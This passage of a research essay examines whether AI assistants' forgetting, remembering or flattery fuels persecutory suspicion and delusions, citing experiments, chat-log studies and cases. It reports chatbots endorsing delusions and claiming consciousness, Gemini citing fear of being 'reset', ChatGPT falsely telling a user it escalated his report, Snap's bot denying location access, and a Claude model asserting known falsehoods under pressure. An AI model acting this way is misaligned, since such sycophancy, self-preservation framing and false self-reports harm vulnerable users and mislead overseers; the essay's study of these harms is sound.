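In these reports, hurt is common and accusations against companies are fairly common, but no report includes a persecutory delusion that clearly began with a memory failure. The reports can't establish how common these reactions are overall, because nobody knows how many users experienced similar losses and said nothing.

The people who post about this are few and unusual. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 61,846 came from 6,270, or nearly ten posts each. Wu's sample has one account for every 128,000 people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025. Lai also points out that people write public posts for an audience and may heighten their grief or outrage to suit it.

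Forum posts can exaggerate how common suspicion is if suspicious users are more likely to post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants lose a memory for 100,000 users, and 1,000 of those users suspect foul play. If one in 20 of the suspicious users posts about it and one in 2,000 of the others does, each group writes about 50 posts. About half the posts would then come from suspicious users, although they are only 1% of the users affected.

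Clinical and press cases are even more selective. Moore and colleagues recruited many of their participants through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Researchers can use such a sample to describe delusions, but not to estimate how often chatbot use leads to them. Journalists had already written about some of the participants, so adding press cases to research cases may count the same person twice.

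The selection can also work in the other direction, because interviews like these could easily miss the users whose suspicion had gone furthest. A user who believes that OpenAI is persecuting them may be reluctant to complain on OpenAI's forum, and would probably not answer a message from a stranger with a new account who wants to talk about their chatbot. Danisan already had trouble with people who only suspected a scam.

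## Is forgetting a greater risk than remembering or agreeing?

On present evidence, forgetting is not the greater risk. No reported persecutory delusion clearly began with a memory failure, but many delusions grew in long conversations with an assistant that kept track of what the user believed and agreed with it. Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions depend on sustained dialogue, so they could not have taken their present form when chatbots lost track of a conversation after a few exchanges. If that is right, forgetting used to protect people, and engineers have been reducing that protection for several years by making chatbots forget less.

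### The April 2025 memory change

On 10 April 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT could now refer to all of a user's past conversations. Some users and families blame that change for a breakdown. Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes a man whose wife came to believe that powerful spirits lived inside ChatGPT. He spoke to another husband in the same position, and they realised that both marriages had begun to unravel after the update. An entrepreneur who was obsessed with ChatGPT for six months had told it about his abusive religious upbringing. He says it took on a religious tone and kept bringing up painful moments from his youth, and he has no explanation for this "other than the long-term memory".

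The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man who died by suicide, makes a similar claim in court. They allege that GPT-4o stored information across conversations to create deeper intimacy, and that this, along with its flattery and humanlike manner, made it more dangerous. According to Dupré, more than 20 lawsuits blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, physical harm or death, and several mention the memory update. These are allegations, and OpenAI has defended its safety work.

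The timing is weak evidence because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT that spring, so the date of the memory update would fit almost any crisis that began around then. OpenAI also released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in late April, which Altman admitted was "glazing" too much. A user who broke down in May had probably used both the memory update and the flattering model, and either could have contributed. Memory may also have made the flattery more persuasive, since praise that draws on someone's childhood is harder to dismiss than generic praise.

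### What a long conversation does to the replies

Experiments can separate these influences better than comparing dates can. Nicholls and colleagues began theirs by creating a delusional conversation. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, and talked to an early GPT-5 model for 116 turns. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

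The researchers then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a new message from Lee. In one message he planned to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he wanted to cut off his family. Raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting help.

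GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average, but it scored 1.65 even without history, and its increase was just short of statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became less risky with more history. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns, apparently because the history contained evidence that Lee was ill.

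The study used one invented conversation and collected one reply from each model for each combination of message and amount of history. The companies have since released newer models. Lee's messages also became more delusional as the conversation went on, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. An equally long chat about something ordinary would probably not do the same harm.

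Lee's delusion was also not persecutory, although Gemini came close to making it so by giving him a reason to fear his relatives. With the full history, Lee asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation. Gemini refused on the grounds that they might try to medicate or "reset" him, which would threaten both Lee and Gemini.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The excerpts averaged about 19 messages. The models wrote their own replies to the users' messages, and another model checked those replies for 16 behaviours. The researchers then repeated the test with more of the preceding conversation.

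For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, by about 4 percentage points. Relationship-building behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest, rose by about 6 points, and attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

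The choice of model mattered more than the extra messages. On the short excerpts, the rate of delusional behaviours was 50.3% in GPT-4o's replies and 15.6% in GPT-5.4's, a difference of about 35 points.

Context made GPT-5.2 safer in one study and GPT-5.4 less safe in the other, possibly because the studies compared different amounts of history. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, whereas DelusionEval mostly started from a short excerpt and added to it. A model may need some history to detect that a user is unwell, but then respond less safely as the conversation continues. Claude's scores in the Lee study fit this pattern, peaking at 2.79 for safety after 50 turns and slipping to 2.47 after 116. But that drop is small, and the two studies differ in too many other ways for this explanation to be more than a guess.

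Neither study tested persistent memory, which OpenAI changed in April 2025. Their finding that a long conversation can make some models worse may not apply to stored notes from earlier conversations.

### Agreement can mislead without any memory

The other suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who studies how people interact with AI, calls agreeableness the main design feature behind AI-fuelled delusional thinking. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

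Their simulated user doesn't know whether vaccines are safe, which they are. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user gives an opinion. The more strongly she believes that vaccines are dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks a piece at random and reports it accurately, while a flattering one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just given.
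4. She revises her belief by Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds she gives the side it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Starting from even odds, she passes 99% certainty once one side is 12 reports ahead (1.5¹² ≈ 130). A chance run of doubts at the start can grow, because each doubt brings a report that supports it and makes the next doubt more likely.

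Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. When every reply was flattering, half the users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when only one reply in ten was flattering, users became that sure significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence, which helped, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which true facts to report. The second warned the user that the chatbot might be flattering her, so she estimated how often it did so as the conversation went on. Far fewer warned users became convinced of the falsehood, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were flattering, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Heavier flattery was easier to notice. A chatbot that selected true facts misled warned users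 more than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The simulated chatbot needs no memory because it responds to the opinion the user has just given, and she carries her growing belief from one round to the next. An assistant that forgot everything after each reply could mislead her just as badly. Agreement can therefore do harm even if the chatbot remembers nothing, at least in a simulation about a single yes-or-no question.

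The same process could feed paranoia. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play an employee with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an event at work, while another copy played the chatbot. In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a real employee might respond differently from a simulated one. Still, the result suggests how agreement could make a suspicion worse. If Ruth says that someone must have deleted Daniel and the assistant agrees, its agreement may do more damage than the memory lapse that prompted her suspicion.

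### What the chat logs can and cannot show

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this kind of mutual influence in the logs of the 19 harmed users. They marked each of about 390,000 messages as delusional or not, then fitted a model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely. For the chatbot's next message, the model has this form:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

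Here z₁ is the summed effect of the user's earlier delusional messages, z₂ is the same sum for the chatbot's, and β₁ and β₂ measure the strength of each influence. Each message's effect fades as the conversation continues. A matching equation predicts the user's messages.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average multiple of the baseline odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
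| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect was almost gone two turns later. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies was weaker at first but lasted longer, so it built up as one delusional reply followed another. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than its agreement with the user.

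This is a correlation. If a conversation stayed on one delusional subject for an hour, the chatbot's messages would resemble each other whether or not each one influenced the next. By these estimates, a reply keeps only about 6% of its original influence after ten more chatbot turns, and even a small context window usually holds more than ten turns. Truncation would therefore delete the oldest replies, which have little influence left, and keep the more influential recent ones.

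The logs are much less informative about forgetting. Moore and colleagues sorted the messages using 28 codes, none of which is specific to memory failures or persecutory beliefs. A message about being watched could fall under the code for delusions, but so could a belief in faster-than-light travel. Another code covers chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, which might include a false promise to remember. That code was among the least reliable, because the labels from the model that did the sorting hardly matched those of human raters (a score of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

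Moore and colleagues, whose codes were better suited to finding flattery than forgetting, report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That total includes messages that only summarise what the user said, which assistants also do in healthy conversations. The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users. Because the researchers counted sycophancy but not forgetting, the logs can't show that agreement did more harm than forgetting.

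Their reading of the transcripts does include some evidence on the other side. Fear that a "conscious" chatbot would be erased came up repeatedly, and it seemed to feed delusions about AI developers, including one user's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide. This is the best evidence so far that the loss of an assistant's memory, or the expectation of it, can contribute to a persecutory belief. But the fear makes sense only to someone who already thinks the chatbot is conscious, and the chatbots had encouraged that belief in all but one of the logs.

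### When the assistant remembers too much

An assistant's memory can also be frightening when it works. Suppose Ruth once told the assistant that Daniel owes a friend money, then forgot saying so. Weeks later the assistant asks her whether the debt is worrying Daniel, and she believes she never mentioned it.

The earlier Bayesian example can be adapted to this, again with invented numbers. Ruth starts with a 1% suspicion that somebody is passing her private messages to the assistant. She thinks a remark like this would have a 50% chance of appearing if they were, and a 0.1% chance otherwise:

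(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 83%

The missing name took Ruth only to 34%. Most people can think of an innocent reason for a computer to lose something, but it is harder to think of one for a computer to know something they never told it. Ruth has forgotten mentioning the debt, just as the woman forgot putting away her purse. She can search her old chats for it, but if she has deleted the one that mentioned it, a saved memory may remain without the evidence of where it came from.

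There is little evidence for this route. Surveillance is a common theme in delusions about technology, and three of the 19 harmed users felt watched, but the summaries of their logs don't link the feeling to anything the chatbot recalled. Hamilton Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London and a co-author of the study with Lee, described a different concern to Scientific American, that chatbots may deepen delusions through a feedback loop by reinforcing what the user believes.

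Users do complain about unwanted recall. Dupré cites a software engineer who mentioned his divorce while planning a summer trip. For months afterwards, ChatGPT kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He was irritated, but he knew where ChatGPT had got the information. It's unexplained recall that could make someone think they were being spied on.

### Can a reset interrupt a delusion?

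If long conversations can make replies worse, starting a new one might help. Nobody appears to have tested this in the middle of a real delusional conversation. The closest evidence comes from the part of the Lee study in which the models saw no history, as they would in a new chat without persistent memory.

By that measure, a reset would have helped most with GPT-4o and Gemini. When asked about its own consciousness, GPT-4o described itself as an "emergent mind" with the full history, but said it had no consciousness or emotions without it. A reset would have helped less with Grok, which was nearly as risky without the history. It could have done harm with Claude and GPT-5.2, which gave safer replies when the history showed how ill Lee had become. Even GPT-4o was not reliably safe in a new chat, where it suggested a paranormal investigator when Lee described an evil being in his mirror.

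The chat logs also suggest that starting a new chat doesn't cure delusions. Fourteen of the 19 harmed users submitted more than one conversation, and they averaged about 340 each. They kept starting new chats and still developed or kept their delusions. Some of those chats must have come before the delusion or been about other things, and persistent memory may have linked the later ones. But a new chat also doesn't change the user's belief, and a user who explains it again puts it back into the context window. The user with the ritual message did this on purpose.

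A reset may also distress the person it is supposed to help. Nicholls and colleagues warn that users may feel gaslit or abandoned when a chatbot that helped to build a delusion abruptly changes its position. After a reset, the user still holds the belief but has lost the companion that helped to create it.

Claude avoided part of this problem because it could still see the conversation. It typically interrupted the story, admitted that it had helped build it, and explained why it was changing course. An assistant that has lost the conversation can't do this because it has no record of what it needs to correct. A model that remembers the conversation and stops agreeing is probably safer for a user in this state than one that forgets it, although nobody has compared the two with real users.

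### Forgetting or unpredictability?

When an assistant forgets a name, unexpectedly mentions a debt or suddenly changes personality, the user can't predict what it will know or how it will behave. This unpredictability may explain suspicion better than forgetting does, because it also covers surprising recall and fits the theories about people who sense that the rules have changed.

Unpredictability doesn't explain most AI-associated delusions. A flattering chatbot is very predictable, and in the typical case it approves of the user's grand ideas every time. Chandra and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that made false claims at random. The random one misled unwarned users less, because its errors didn't follow their opinions. For warned users, the order reversed when at least 80% of replies were unreliable, because random errors were then harder to detect than constant flattery.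 Agreement is the better explanation for delusions of grandeur. Unpredictability is at most a possible explanation for some persecutory delusions, and nobody has tested it directly.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effects of forgetting from those of unpredictability. Researchers would give groups of healthy volunteers assistants that recall different shares of what the volunteers tell them, and later ask the volunteers whether anyone might have interfered. If an assistant recalls each fact with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so recall is least predictable when p is one half.

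| Share of facts recalled | Variance | Suspicion if forgetting is the cause | Suspicion if unpredictability is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Lowest | Low |
| 90% | 0.09 | Slightly higher | Moderate |
| 50% | 0.25 | Higher | Highest |
| 10% | 0.09 | Higher still | Moderate |
| 0% | 0 | Highest | Low |

People might get used to an assistant that always recalls half of what they say, so another group should have one that recalls 90% of facts in some weeks and 10% in others, without warning, but still averages 50%. If suspicion depends on a sense that the rules have changed, this group should be the most suspicious. A further group could have an assistant with perfect recall that occasionally brings up details the volunteers mentioned long ago and have probably forgotten. Any suspicion in that group could not be caused by the assistant forgetting.

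Researchers could also test this with existing logs. They could add codes for memory failures and persecutory beliefs, then check whether persecutory messages become more common after the chatbot forgets something, surprises the user by remembering something, or agrees with a suspicion. Mehta and colleagues have already built a model that could estimate how long each effect lasts. Only researchers with access to the full transcripts could run this test, because the data Mehta and colleagues plan to release show whether each message was delusional but don't include its text.

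## Can an assistant tell the truth about its own memory?

Ruth's obvious next step is to ask the assistant why it forgot Daniel. It will nearly always give an answer that probably sounds reasonable, but the answer may well be a guess, because the model often has no access to the cause. The forum user's three conflicting explanations were probably guesses too.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use "self-report" for a statement that a model makes about its own nature, workings or behaviour. Self-reports about memory range from fairly reliable to worthless, depending mostly on what information the model has when it writes them.

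### What the model has to go on

A model keeps nothing between replies and works only from the text in its context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the contents of that window as the conversation, the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), stored memories, documents the application has looked up, and descriptions of the tools the model can use. Anything else is "invisible to the model".

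Suppose truncation has removed the messages from Ruth's first evening. When she asks her question, the application sends the model a conversation that begins on the second evening. Unless the software adds a note about the missing messages, the model can't distinguish this from a conversation that began that evening. It then writes a plausible reply to her question about forgetting, based largely on what people had written about chatbots before its training ended.

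That information may be out of date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for one of Claude's models, gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. In August, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude gained a setting that keeps topics such as health out of its memory unless the user opts in. Daniel's illness might well be one of those topics. If Ruth were using Claude, the explanation could be this setting, which was introduced after the model's knowledge cutoff. The published prompt mentions two other memory settings but not this one.

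| Question about the lapse | What the model can use to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is Daniel in the conversation it received? | The text itself, though it may overlook a mention |
| Do the stored notes mention him? | The notes, if the application included them |
| Has an older part of the conversation dropped out? | Nothing, unless the software has added a notice or a summary |
| What did the missing part say? | Only what a summary or a search of past chats brings back |
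| How full is the context window? | A rough estimate, unless the software supplies a count |
| Did somebody switch memory off? | Perhaps signs that memory is off now, but not who changed it or when |
| Did another model write yesterday's replies? | Often only a general warning that this can happen |

The Opus 5 prompt contains such a warning. According to the prompt, users can switch models mid-conversation, and a safety mechanism sometimes redirects questions from the newer Fable models to Opus 5. Opus 5 could therefore tell a puzzled user that redirection happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the published prompt doesn't show whether it happened in her session.

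### Gaps are hard to notice

Models can be bad at noticing missing text even when they have the complete version to compare it with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. A simple computer program could do this perfectly. In the poetry version, the model was told it was helping a student who had recited a poem from memory. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model overlooks a missing line or names one that is still there. On the poems, GPT-4o scored 38.4, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 87.3.

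Additions were much easier to detect. When Fu and colleagues inserted passages from Harry Potter into the poems, all three models they tried scored close to 99.5. They suggest that models miss deletions because they work by giving more or less attention to each piece of text, and a deleted line leaves no text to attend to. To test this idea, they put a "missing line" marker in each gap. Across all the tests, Llama 4 Maverick's average score rose from 40.2 to 62.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 83.3.

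Newer models would probably do better. But Ruth's assistant has a harder task than any of these models had, since it receives only the shortened copy. A marker in her conversation would show that something was gone, though not what, and that might be enough to keep the model from assuring her that she had never explained who Daniel was.

Models are also poor at judging how full their context window is. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which three models estimated the length of the same 50 inputs. With longer inputs, they tended to repeat a few figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. GPT-5.4's estimates were the closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. The researchers concluded that hints from the surrounding software could help substantially.

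Engineers who need a dependable figure have the software do the counting. In *ContextBudget* (2026), a design for AI agents that search for information, the software works out how much space will be left before it loads a search result:

space left = (maximum − 1,000) − tokens in use − tokens in the new result

If a window holds 32,000 tokens, with 24,000 in use and a result of 4,000 waiting, 3,000 tokens would be left, or about 10% of the usable space. The software puts that figure into the prompt, and the model selects which older material to condense. *BAGEN* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. The software gives the model the number of tokens used in each turn and the limit, and the model estimates whether it can finish the task in the remaining space.

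A count still doesn't show what the model has already lost. LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, a ready-made instruction for developers of AI agents, warns the model that its context window "might be reset at any moment". It tells the model to save its progress in a memory directory and to look there before doing anything else. A model that finds notes there can infer that it has probably worked on the task before.

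### Could a model detect the loss from inside?

Several research groups have tested whether models have any access to their own internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the results mixed. It describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, so it apparently had some information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal. Song and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

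In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) took the pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, added it to a model's processing, and examined what the model then reported about itself. Some models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept. Some could also distinguish their own replies from text that the researchers had inserted as if the models had written it. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

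The dispute since then has been about what the models are noticing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input, so they may only be detecting that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tried to rule out clues in the text by changing a model's hidden states without changing the visible text. It identified internal components that influenced whether the model reported a change and where in the text the model located it. This is better evidence that some reports depend on internal states, though the task was narrow and artificial.

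These experiments wouldn't help Ruth much, because they concern states that exist in the model while it is working. Text that the application removed beforehand leaves no such state, so even a perfectly introspective model would find no trace of it. Introspection could help only if Daniel's name was in the window and the model overlooked it, and the evidence for that case is discouraging. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. If models often omit what influenced them, they are unlikely to report reliably what they overlooked.

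A model can sometimes infer its own state from visible evidence. Comșa and Shanahan describe one that correctly inferred its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They accept this as a minimal form of introspection, but reject another model's account of how it had produced a piece of creative writing. Similarly, an assistant that finds a summary at the top of a conversation can correctly infer that the software has condensed the earlier part.

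### The report that never reached OpenAI

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, shows how convincing a chatbot's false claims about itself can be. Over about 300 hours in 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised what had happened, he tried to report it to OpenAI through ChatGPT. It told him it was escalating the conversation inside the company and had "marked [it] for human review as a high-severity incident". According to Futurism, when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical internal alert.

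ChatGPT had no ability to escalate anything. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports how Steven Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, checked the claim. Adler read the whole conversation and knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability when he worked there. Its replies were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had since added it. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. (OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the responses to people in distress.)

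A former safety researcher had to ask the company about the claim, so an ordinary user had little chance of judging it from the chat alone. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff, but according to Adler their replies were mostly generic and included advice about personalisation settings.

Brooks asked about an action and Ruth about a memory, but both questions concern events outside the context window. A false answer could harm Ruth. In the earlier Bayesian example, the lapse raised her suspicion of tampering to 34%. Suppose she now asks whether somebody deleted Daniel, and the assistant says yes. If she thinks it would say yes 90% of the time after a real deletion and only 5% otherwise, the answer multiplies her odds by 18 and raises her suspicion to 90%. But a model that can't detect deletions is equally likely to say yes in either case, so her suspicion should stay at 34%. A reassuring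 no shouldn't change it either.

### When the company supplies the false answer

In April 2023 Snap began rolling out My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's models, to all 750 million monthly users of Snapchat. The bot told users that it had no access to their location, then used their location in its answers. Fortune (2023) reported that Snap seemed to have instructed it to deny having access. If so, the model didn't invent the denial, and better introspection would not have prevented it.

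Snap (2023) replied that the bot could use a person's location only if that person had already shared it with Snapchat. It also said it had updated My AI to make clear when the bot had access to a user's location and when it didn't. But The Washington Times (2023) reported that the bot might keep access for a while after a user stopped sharing, and that Snap did not specify how long. A user who had just turned sharing off and then got a recommendation for a nearby restaurant would have had good reason to think the setting was a sham.

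According to Snap, its My AI assistant draws only on the previous 24 hours of content for its replies, but the service retains older messages. If a user asked whether it remembered last week's conversation, "no" would be accurate because the model can't use those messages, but it would mislead the user about whether Snap still has them.

Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, so outsiders can track some changes in what it tells its models about memory. The prompt for Claude 4, which Willison quotes, had the model tell dissatisfied users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation". The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 doesn't contain that line, and it lists memory and search of past chats among the features a user can turn on. The old and new instructions may have overlapped at some point, since an unofficial comparison of Claude's prompts on Mintlify quotes an instruction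 to ignore previous instructions that denied access to earlier conversations. A model given both could easily give a muddled answer.

The published text is also incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of each current prompt, and that some chats use versions it doesn't publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt. The model replied that the rule came from additional blocks of instructions, which also included notes on the memory system and the tools for searching past chats. This reply is a self-report, but a relatively trustworthy kind, because the model was describing text in its context window.

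The Opus 5 prompt has no rule for explaining a memory failure. For questions about the product or the user's account, the model should say that it doesn't know and direct the user to Anthropic's support site, which is honest but wouldn't tell Ruth much. The prompt is more restrictive when users seem to be losing touch with reality, in which case Claude should raise its concerns kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior". That may prevent a long argument over who said what, but it could also leave a frightened user without an explanation of why the assistant's manner has changed. In the experiment with Lee, Claude's safer replies typically included such an explanation.

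A company may also be able to get its assistant to give a false denial. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. At least in some circumstances, it more often follows system prompts to assert things it knows to be false.

### The case for keeping quiet

There are good reasons for an assistant not to talk about its memory all the time. A friend who explained how they knew each fact before mentioning it would be exhausting. At ten exchanges an evening, Ruth would get about 300 notices a month if every reply came with one, and she would soon stop reading them. Constant reminders that the assistant keeps notes on her could also make her feel watched. And if the model wrote the notices itself, some of them would be wrong.

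The argument against hidden memory is that it makes an assistant harder to predict. Willison wants to know as much as possible about what goes into the context window so he can anticipate how it will affect the replies. In 2025 he praised Claude for showing its searches of past chats as they happened, and he complained that ChatGPT relied on a "dossier" about the user. The difference has since narrowed. Claude now also keeps a running summary of what it has learned about a user, as Syracuse University explains to its staff and students, though the user can read the summary.

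Memory can stay in the background without being secret. Few Snapchat users would have wanted My AI to announce their location in every message. The problem was its false answer when they asked about it. An assistant could use its notes without mentioning them, as long as the user can inspect them and gets a true answer to a direct question.

### Who should answer what

The software should report events outside the context window, because it can keep a record of them. For example, it should report whether it has removed or condensed text, whether a memory setting has changed, which model wrote a reply and whether a report has reached the company. Anthropic already offers developers a test feature that reports which blocks of a model's earlier reasoning the system has dropped. The model can pass on such information if the software gives it the record, but it shouldn't reconstruct the record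 from memory.

The model's statements about the text it has received are more reliable. If it quotes a message from Tuesday in which Ruth mentioned Daniel, she can check the quote. It can also list common causes of forgetting, as long as it presents them as possibilities and states that it can't tell which one applies. Its reports that something is absent are much less reliable, because models overlook things. "I can't find Daniel in the text I have" may be wrong for that reason, but it is at least limited to the text the model has, while "You never told me about Daniel" covers the whole history of the conversation, which the model may not have.

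## Which explanations lower suspicion, and which raise it?

Even if the software gives Ruth the true cause, she may not find it reassuring. Much of the evidence on which explanations reassure people comes from cockpits, an online course and Facebook, so it applies to a chatbot's memory loss only by analogy. The analogies are fairly close, because in each case a machine did something people didn't expect, and researchers recorded what happened when they got an explanation, a poor one or none.

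### What is it doing now?

Airline pilots have worked for decades with a machine that can change its behaviour without an instruction. The flight management system steers a plane along a route the pilots have typed in. It has many modes, or ways of controlling the flight, and sometimes switches between them by itself. For example, if a plane is descending so steeply that its speed leaves the permitted range, the system can switch modes, and the rate of descent may change dramatically.

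Researchers call the result an automation surprise. For a study in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the system had surprised them. The 135 who replied sent in 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots who had been surprised were probably the most likely to reply, but an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots had also found that about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft were still being surprised. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts later surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who each had about three such surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences.

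One flight crew reported a problem that resembles the stale memories of AI assistants. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. The plane kept flying level past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots by the time they worked out why.

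In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), Woods and Sarter conclude that such surprises are most likely when three things coincide:

1. The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
2. The user has gaps in their understanding of how it works.
3. The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Ruth's evening has all three. The application automatically dropped or condensed old text, she has never heard of a context window, and nothing on the screen changed.

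The cockpit display showed the current mode, but crews generally discovered a problem only when the plane behaved oddly. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish the availability of data from its observability, which depends on how much work a person must do to interpret the data. One pilot told them that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it". By this standard, a help page about context limits makes the information available to Ruth but hardly observable, and she will still find out that the assistant has forgotten when it asks "Who is Daniel?"

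Woods and Sarter warn that a system can give feedback too often and too early, or too rarely and too late, so adding more alarms is not the answer either. They recommend copying a good co-pilot, who would mention that the plane was getting harder to hold steady before losing control of it. The equivalent for Ruth would be a state notice (a message about what the assistant can see, has lost or has had changed) that appeared while her first evening was still in the window. If the notice came after the lapse, she would have to weigh it against whatever she had already concluded.

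As far as the survey shows, none of this led the pilots to suspect anyone. Their reports fell into nine categories, all technical. The survey asked about a technical system, so it was unlikely to pick up anything else. But pilots also have training, manuals and colleagues who have seen the same behaviour. Woods and Sarter quote a joke definition of a software agent as a program so obscure that its user must "think of it as a quirky, but powerful, person". It is much easier to mistake a program for a person when it is a chatbot that has asked about your brother for five weeks.

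### A reason for the error

An experiment can show more directly whether an explanation helps. For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of countryside and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide.

The students at first assumed that the aid was reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had told them why it might err (for example, because a tree's shadow can look like a man). Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

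This fits the distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty. Once the students had a reason for occasional mistakes, a mistake no longer meant that the aid was broken. It also agrees with the hearing-loss experiment, in which students who knew why they were deaf did not become suspicious, and has the advantage of using a machine and no hypnosis. But these students doubted the aid's competence, and nobody asked them to consider whether it was hostile. The result is therefore better evidence about the second and third links in Ruth's chain, surprise and the missing cause, than about the fourth, where she infers intent.

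The explanation also increased trust even when the aid did not deserve it. Knowing why errors happen doesn't tell a user how many to expect. If Ruth learns that long conversations overflow, she may rightly stop worrying about intruders but still make the mistake of relying on the assistant to remember which medicines Daniel is taking.

### How much detail?

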